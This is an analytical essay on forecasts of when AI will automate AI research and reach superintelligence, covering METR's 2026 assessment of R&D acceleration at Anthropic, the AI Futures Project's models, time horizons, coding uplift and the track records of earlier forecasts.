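Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he accepts the report as evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research, but not about the next step, from SAR to TED-AI. People who expect a long wait often agree that automated AI research may come soon, but think AI would then need data from fields such as medicine, law and management that it can't collect inside a data centre. Measuring research speed at Anthropic doesn't show whether they are right. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains some of Anthropic's acceleration.

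The forecaster Tom Davidson also separates these steps, but sees the report as evidence for both. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he updates strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon, and moderately towards progress then accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Tadepalli's point is still a good objection to moving both dates by the same amount. Even if SAR arrives in 2027, how soon TED-AI follows depends partly on how hard it is for AI to learn the rest of the world's work, which METR did not study.

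The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. Yet in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 percent. Patel found that the two agreed on more than he had expected, and both said the chance was high enough to need a serious plan. Erdil's estimate, made in November 2026, covers only about two years, but it is about the same as the chance that the LEAP experts gave AGI by 2039.

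The definitions account for some of the difference between these people and the panel. The LEAP question requires a product on sale at a limited price and the agreement of most panelists. Christiano's one-third also assumes that nobody slows down, while the panelists had to allow for regulation, war and other obstacles. The panel also answered six months earlier. But these differences seem too small to explain the gap between a 33 percent chance within one year and a 20 percent chance within thirteen. Christiano and Patel think automated AI research will lead to superintelligence quickly, and most of the panel apparently didn't think so in May.

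The November forecasts are also less independent than they look. Nearly all of these people were reacting to the same report and the same mathematics. Patel thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working on the essay with him, and published his interview with Christiano three days later. Mowshowitz was writing about Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project. If METR's estimate turned out to be badly wrong, most of these forecasts would have to change at once. People are also more likely to write about their views when they have changed them, so a count of November's essays would exaggerate how far expert opinion has moved.

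### How accurate surveyed forecasters have been

Surveyed forecasters have usually expected specific AI abilities to arrive later than they did. In 2022, the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey thought AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. A year later, their estimate was 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI could arguably do this in 2023 and certainly could by 2024.

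In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The questions covered nuclear war, climate, pandemics and AI. On AI, the superforecasters often expected slower progress than the experts did. They gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Skill at forecasting geopolitics, where predicting little change is often right, may be poor preparation for forecasting a technology that improves this fast.

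The LEAP panel has had a similar surprise. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so in 2026. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, since events with a 60 percent chance should often happen. But if the yearly chance was constant, 60 percent over fifteen years is only about 6 percent a year, so most of the experts must have thought it unlikely to happen so soon.

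In Wave 8 the Institute also asked about METR's time horizons for software tasks. When the survey opened, the longest task that AI could complete with 80 percent success took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028 and the public in 2037. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is less than one and a half doublings from eight hours.

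The panel's date for AGI is not necessarily decades too late as well. One reason is that a question about *when* AI will do something can be settled early only if AI does it early. The Python forecast could be proved too slow by 2024, but a forecast that was ten years too fast would still be unresolved. Questions with a fixed deadline, like the one about the Olympiad, don't have this problem, but forecasters underestimated AI's progress on that one too.

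Forecasts of general AI have also sometimes been too early. In 2023 The Decoder reported that Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in January 2026, whereas about a year earlier they had expected it in October 2042. January 2026 passed without it, and the median is now September 2027. By then AI was already far better at mathematics than the SAT requires, but the forecast was for one system that could do everything on a list, so a single missing skill is enough to delay it. The LEAP definition of AGI is similar but much broader. A single profession in which AI still trailed experts could delay the date for years after AI had overtaken experts in all the others.

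## Forecasts that extrapolate measured trends

A forecaster can also work out a date from a trend by choosing a measure of AI's ability, fitting a curve to the measure's growth so far, and guessing what level it will have reached when AI passes the milestone. The forecast date is when the curve reaches that level. Past data help with the measure and the curve, but the level is mostly guesswork because nobody has yet seen an AI that meets the milestone.

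Early forecasts of this kind extrapolated computing power and used the human brain as the benchmark. The AI Futures Project lists several. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 changed this to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has since 2001 given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and arrived at a median of 2050. The Project thinks this method has done surprisingly well compared with other predictions at the time. That seems right for Kurzweil and Legg, but Moravec's first date was wrong and his second may well be too late.

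The Project's own AI Futures Model starts from what AI systems can do. Its first version relied on METR's time horizons, and an August 2026 update added coding uplift and company revenue.

### Time horizons

To measure a time horizon, METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and to an AI. It times the people, then fits a curve to show how the AI's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve shows the AI succeeding 80 percent of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an 80 percent horizon of 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

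METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

Turning this into a date for an Automated Coder (AC) requires guessing the time horizon an AC needs. In April 2026 Kokotajlo guessed one year of work, or about 2,000 hours, and put the doubling time at four months. Going from 3.1 hours to 2,000 takes 9.3 doublings, or 37 months, so a plain exponential starting in April 2026 reaches that horizon in May 2029. A few months earlier, Lifland had guessed 125 years of work, which adds seven doublings and moves the date to late 2031. If one month of work is enough, the date is March 2028.

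The measurements are noisy too. METR's 95 percent interval for the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At one doubling every four months, the top of that range is 14 months of progress beyond the bottom. Kokotajlo noticed two other flaws. The people who did the longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those who did the shorter ones, and a model that gets better at some tasks can end up with a shorter horizon because of the way METR fits its curve.

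METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR said that most of the tasks behind its original figures took people eight hours or less, and that it would have to build much longer ones. Longer tasks cost more to build, and paying people to attempt them costs more too. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, just when knowing whether horizons were rising sharply would be most useful. As of early October 2026, METR had last updated its public page on 8 May.

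### Coding uplift

The Project now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors extrapolate uplift minus one, which they expect to grow roughly exponentially for now. If U is today's uplift, d the time that uplift minus one takes to double, and A the uplift at which AI counts as an AC, the wait is

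t = d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's inputs in August were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an AC level of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an AC arrives in May 2028.

Each of these inputs is open to dispute. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made them 4 times as productive, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that uplift minus one was doubling every two months. The April estimate was for Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. A METR study found a much lower uplift, between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was an underestimate because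 people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months | May 2027 |
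| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |

Using the estimate from Anthropic's staff instead of Kokotajlo's makes the date a year earlier, and using the bottom of METR's range makes it two years later. The AC level matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value implied by the full AI Futures Model, adds only about four months. This is the main reason given for preferring uplift to time horizons, for which plausible AC levels range from a month to more than a century.

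Nobody measures uplift well. The writer Benjamin Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that software engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI was helping them. If Anthropic's staff always overestimate uplift by the same proportion, the starting point is wrong but the doubling time is still right. If they overestimate it more each time a better model comes out, both are wrong.

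### Revenue

Revenue is harder to exaggerate, because customers have to pay it. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, fits the leading AI company's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and finds that revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points. It then guesses how much the company will be earning when it first has an AC. It also assumes that revenue growth is about to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, even though Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years.

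A company's revenue also depends on its profit margins and on how many of its chips it uses to serve customers. Shifts in market share can make combined revenue growth accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. For most of this time OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so part of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

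The Project tried a cruder extrapolation in December 2025. Revenue of $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The Project admitted that this was somewhat silly, since every fast-growing technology industry so far has eventually levelled off.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three measures gave nearly the same date for AC, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that fit their existing beliefs. They tried to choose their inputs before looking at the results, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before settling on his uplift inputs.

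### How the Project's dates moved

The full AI Futures Model adds feedback to these curves. As AI takes over more of the coding, a company can run experiments faster, which brings better AI sooner. The model's inputs include the company's computing power and research staff, whose growth may slow as chips, money or electricity run short. After AC, the model tracks research taste until AI matches the best human researcher, which makes it a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Repeated runs with different inputs produce a spread of dates. Only some of the inputs rest on data, and the rest are what the authors call intuitive guesses.

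| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | About 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The first row is for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than AC.

The forecast dates moved later in December 2025 mostly because the model changed. With Lifland's central inputs, one version of the *AI 2027* model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicted one in December 2031. About two of those five extra years came from expecting AI to help less before it could fully automate coding. The old model had mistakenly left out the growing difficulty of finding software improvements, and a bug in it exaggerated how useful intermediate AI systems would be. Three other changes added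 about a year each: slower growth in chips and staff, accounting for the computing power that experiments use, and revised inputs, mainly for time horizons.

These changes to the model moved the forecast dates more than any AI developments in the eight months since *AI 2027* was published. The model could still contain other mistakes of the same size, so Lifland's own forecast gives later dates than the model's output.

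The April 2026 change was a response to evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut the horizon needed for an AC from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon grows exponentially at a constant rate, that cut alone moves the forecast for an AC about six months earlier.

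By August the model used more kinds of evidence, but its authors still disagreed. Kokotajlo put 80 percent of his probability between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland put 80 percent of his between June 2027 and October 2070. The third author, Brendan Halstead, had a median of January 2029. Although all three used the same model, their earliest and latest medians were more than two years apart.

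### The November 2026 forecast

Under the November forecast, if nobody slowed down, SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) had a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. This was a large change from August, when even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI progress at the company was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. They then used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

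| Method | Date for SAR | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | Continues the recent pace of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration |
| Labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Continues the growth in how much researchers say AI speeds them up |
| Automation levels | Late 2027 | Continues Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research work AI does |
| Uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Continues the growth in how much extra uplift each ECI point brings |
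| Tom Davidson's simple model | During 2027 | Assumes that software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 | Keeps only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 |

The last method gives the earliest date, but there is good reason to be wary of it. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. When something so unlikely happens, the model may be wrong, but filtering keeps the model and discards the runs that don't match the new evidence. The few runs left are unusually fast, and they naturally stay fast. Also requiring that AI's contribution in May 2026 had been only 1.2-fold made the predicted dates later.

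Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusions. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main result.

The straight-line forecast from research taste is more persuasive because it needs fewer assumptions. It gives 2027 even if AI's help doesn't keep growing. But it assumes that the recent pace is real and will last. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic had been anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Most of the other methods also depend on METR's report or on what Anthropic and its staff say about themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would be.

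Mowshowitz adds that small differences in how fast progress accelerates produce very different dates. Extrapolating the acceleration itself gives even earlier dates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the speed-up compounds, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In 2020, Cotra's median date for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's was 2050.

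### How *AI 2027* compares with what happened

*AI 2027* contains dozens of dated predictions, so readers can check it as time passes. Its authors were never certain that events would move as fast as it describes. One of them described it on Astral Codex Ten as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that he saw about a 20 percent chance of events moving even faster.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each measure had moved with the pace predicted in the scenario. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, or 75 percent when they averaged individual predictions instead of categories. They later raised the 65 percent figure to 75, and in August 2026 they put the pace between 70 and 90 percent. At 75 percent, an AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028.

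The results behind this average vary widely. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was expected. But OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The originally published graph of predicted time horizons contained an error. Actual horizons grew at 66 percent of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the model it was meant to show.

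In the scenario, the Chinese government also merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026. The authors concluded in August that this had probably not happened. They said they were most wrong about public attention to AI, because the survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months. In the scenario, the largest AI company is earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

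In February, AI's effect on the speed of software research was among the measures behind schedule, largely because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. This measure matters more to the rest of the scenario than benchmark scores or company valuations, because the scenario's takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research. But a single assessment of one company is weak evidence that the whole scenario is ahead of schedule.

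### The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster who fits a trend also has to decide how far back the data should go. AI progress sped up in 2024, when companies began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecast based on the slower rate would put any higher score more than twice as far in the future.

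Many forecasters expected the faster rate to be temporary. The companies were moving a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. Once it made up much of the total, they could no longer increase it so quickly. *METR Time Horizons* argued that this would probably slow growth in 2026 or 2027, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo also thought a slowdown within two years was more likely than not. Todd had placed many of his early-2025 forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one, and most of them turned out too slow. The argument for a slowdown was reasonable, but the slowdown hasn't happened so far.

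Scores have since risen well above the faster trend. The best score in June 2026 was 162.5, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At 14 points a year, the best score would have reached 174 in about April 2027, but Globaia lists 174 as the current best, so AI reached that score months early. But Epoch's estimate of any single score is uncertain by several points, and a new model can score well above the trend without changing the long-term rate.

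It is hard to tell from the data whether the trend is a curve or two straight lines. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight trend shapes on four measures. The researchers fitted each shape to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's 50 percent horizon and an index of mathematics tests), progress had clearly sped up. The best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for models without reasoning and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. But on any single measure, several curves that bend upward did about as well.

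These eight curves fit the past data similarly but give very different forecasts for 2028. One, a hyperbola, goes to infinity on a definite date, while a straight line adds the same number of points each year. Six months of accurate prediction isn't enough to show which curve will hold for two years.

The ECI has no natural level for AGI either. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150 points, so a score shows how one model compares with others, but not how close it is to replacing a researcher. To get a date for AGI from the ECI, the AI Futures Project has to connect it to something else, such as uplift or revenue.

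### The faster-than-exponential curve

The most disputed assumption in the AI Futures Model is that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially even without AI speeding up research. The authors reason that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length, so its time horizon will be infinite, which exponential growth could never reach.

The discussion of the model on the AI Futures Project's site includes a simple example of how an AI's horizon could grow faster and faster. In it, an AI starts a task one point ahead of a person because it works quickly and knows a lot. The person then gains one point an hour, and the AI gains less. If the AI gains half a point an hour, the person catches up after two hours, and that is the AI's horizon. At 0.9 points an hour the person needs ten hours, and at 0.99 a hundred. If the AI also gains one point an hour, the person never catches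 up. Steady improvement in the AI's rate of progress would therefore lengthen its horizon by larger and larger amounts.

A physicist replied that neither people nor AI gain points at a steady rate. Extra effort usually brings smaller and smaller gains, then none. An AI also doesn't need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. A programmer might spend ten years of a 40-year career writing software, so an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon would already surpass what any one person could do. Chess programs passed the best humans long ago and kept improving at an ordinary pace.

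A different objection, from a commenter on Todd's article, is that long tasks seem to need skills that shorter ones don't teach. For example, a junior programmer who can handle tasks of several weeks can't necessarily run a project of several years.

These are good objections, and the choice of curve makes a large difference. With Kokotajlo's other inputs in December 2025, a plain exponential moved his date for AC from 2029 to 2034. Using the recent four-month doubling time instead brought it back to 2030. The faster curve remained the model's default, but visitors to its website could choose an exponential. The model's switch to coding uplift in August also made the dispute less important, because uplift needs far fewer doublings to reach AC.

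A forecaster can reject the faster curve without expecting a later date. The physicist thought a one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability might already be enough for a superhuman coder. On the plain exponential, AI would reach that horizon in March 2028, slightly before the mid-2028 median that Kokotajlo gave in April.

Another reader argued that the required horizon was too long because METR tests models with fairly basic software, and better tools for splitting up a project and checking each part would let the same model do longer work. The Project agreed that this was a reasonable concern and might justify a somewhat shorter horizon, but it hadn't made the adjustment because the effect didn't seem big enough to be worth estimating. The Project also understood that METR had since tried other tools and was a little more confident that its tests showed what the models could do.

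### From benchmarks to real work

All these forecasts also have to infer from a measured ability whether an AI could do a job. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, but an 80 percent horizon of only 70 minutes. An employer who wanted to leave it unsupervised would care more about the 80 percent horizon, and might want 99 percent reliability. Todd adds that METR's tasks are more clearly defined than much of what researchers do.

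Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of problems. The fourth measure in its study, an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming puzzles, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each puzzle and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't trained them much for such conditions. The study had few early WeirdML results for comparison, so it could have missed an acceleration, but progress in work that is harder to check may also have been slower than the ECI suggests.

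The AI Futures Project's shift to uplift and revenue partly answers this criticism, because both measures come from people using AI in their jobs. Kokotajlo had already said in December that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than time horizons if he had the data. But uplift at an AI company doesn't address Tadepalli's objection about the step from AI research to other kinds of work. The project described that step in its December model as very rough.

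## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Many of the November 2026 forecasts depend on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before it appeared, outsiders had to judge how much AI speeds up AI research from public benchmarks, experiments with programmers, or what companies chose to publish about themselves. METR examined internal data at a leading company but could publish only part of what it saw.

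### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

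The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which tracks progress on benchmarks. Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, according to PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026). The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

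Adding newer, unreleased models to the graph raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. These models also make it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue this.

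The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the error in each model's score. To merge many benchmarks into one scale, METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fit the data about equally well.

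When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.9 could still be about right for Anthropic.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have been surprising. Most of the team agreed, but not all. The judgment draws on evidence that the public can't see, and it covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that a computer or language model can grade.

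### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is causing the speedup. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, at about the time that reasoning models appeared. That increase in pace was almost as large as the recent one at Anthropic, and it happened when AI could do very little research.

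According to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR confidently ruled out one alternative explanation for the acceleration, that Anthropic's training runs had started growing faster. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues used this guess to get their figure of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. The guess also implies that Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help.

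Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they were trying far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic has more computing power for experiments, and the public findings don't rule this out, because experiments and the main training runs use chips separately.

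AI is mostly helping people do research rather than doing it for them. METR understood that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon could.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what had been removed. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder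 to check.

The reason is plausible, since Anthropic's rivals could use an account of what sped up its research to decide what to copy. Outsiders can argue about the 1.9 because METR published the method and its alternatives, but the reasons for the 80 percent, which matters more for forecasting, are mostly in the redacted part. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a full release might not settle the matter.

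A few other details matter for how much to trust METR's judgment. Midway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. None of this suggests that the estimate is too high rather than too low.

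METR could also compare Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version. In the public report, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up its research by less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration.

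The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning threshold. Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. The true value could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3, so these measurements are too imprecise to show whether the company has crossed the threshold.

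### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimated how much more. The calculation has three steps, each of which depends on assumptions that could be wrong.

The first step is about algorithms. Effective compute grows through both training computation and better algorithms, and its growth rate is the sum of the two growth rates. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate *a* and training computation at a rate *c*. To double the total while *c* stays the same, algorithms have to supply 2(*a* + *c*) − *c*, which is

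2 + *c*/*a*

times their old rate. If algorithms and computation used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as computation, the answer is 2.5 times. Cotra's range for a full doubling is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because AI may be responsible for only part of the acceleration.

This step assumes that training computation is still growing at its old rate, which METR's finding supports. It also assumes that if scores on Anthropic's index rise twice as fast, effective compute is growing twice as fast. This second assumption is less certain, because a company can raise its benchmark scores by training for the kinds of tasks the benchmarks contain.

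The second step goes from algorithms to labour. Finding a better algorithm takes people to think of ideas and write code, and it takes chips to test the ideas. Cotra uses a simple Cobb–Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and gives them roughly equal importance:

pace of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power keeps growing along its past trend, doubling the pace of algorithmic improvement takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

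The equal weighting is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If labour had a weight of 40 percent instead of 50, the range would be about 6 to 16. At 60 percent, it would be about 3 to 6. The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a lack of chips, which would be false if researchers eventually ran out of useful things to do while waiting for experiments.

The third step allows for problems getting harder. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy improvements faster, so each new one takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies kept progress steady by hiring more people and buying more chips. Human staff is still growing at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the faster pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the necessary uplift has reached about 10, but considers much higher or lower numbers plausible.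 This step depends on how quickly problems get harder and how long AI has been speeding things up, and no one has measured either well.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 in this sense to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside the company. Ten times as many researchers wouldn't achieve as much, because they would have to coordinate and would often duplicate one another's work.

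The first two steps also work in reverse, which is useful for checking other people's estimates of uplift. The table leaves out the third step. The range in the last column comes from assuming that algorithms used to supply either half or two thirds of the growth in effective compute.

| Uplift across all research labour | Whose figure | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Overall pace of progress |
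|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Greenblatt, earlier in 2026 | 1.3 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |
| 4 | Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 2 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 10 | Cotra, November 2026 | 3.2 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times |
| 12 | Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 3.5 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

Greenblatt's low estimate of uplift fits his expectation, quoted by Mowshowitz, that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anyone who now accepts METR's doubling must reject either Greenblatt's estimate or the model behind the table.

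The last row comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which employees voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra was surprised by how closely this matched the calculated 10. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and an employee's "own work" may leave out the meetings, decisions and waiting that a figure for all research labour has to include. People are also not good at judging how much AI helps them, which makes the match less meaningful.

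### How far to trust self-reported uplift

METR's trial with software developers is the best-known reason for doubt. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, though the developers had believed it was making them faster. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as 2 to 39 percent, so the slowdown could have been very small.

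This doesn't mean that AI slows down Anthropic's staff in late 2026, because the tools are far better and most people at an AI company have had much more practice with them. But people can still use a tool every day and misjudge how it affects their speed. Someone who watches an AI write a page of code in a minute may forget the half hour spent fixing it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers, to measure the effect of newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the results were unreliable. METR had lost developers who didn't want to work without AI, and cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 had changed who was willing to join. It also couldn't properly time people who ran several AI agents at once. The raw results showed some speed-up, and the researchers thought that AI probably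 helped more by early 2026, but they considered their data very weak evidence of how much.

The most rigorous method, which is to choose at random which tasks people do with AI and which they do without it, is becoming harder to use as AI improves. A company could still require its staff to do some tasks without AI, but this would be expensive if AI sped up their work tenfold.

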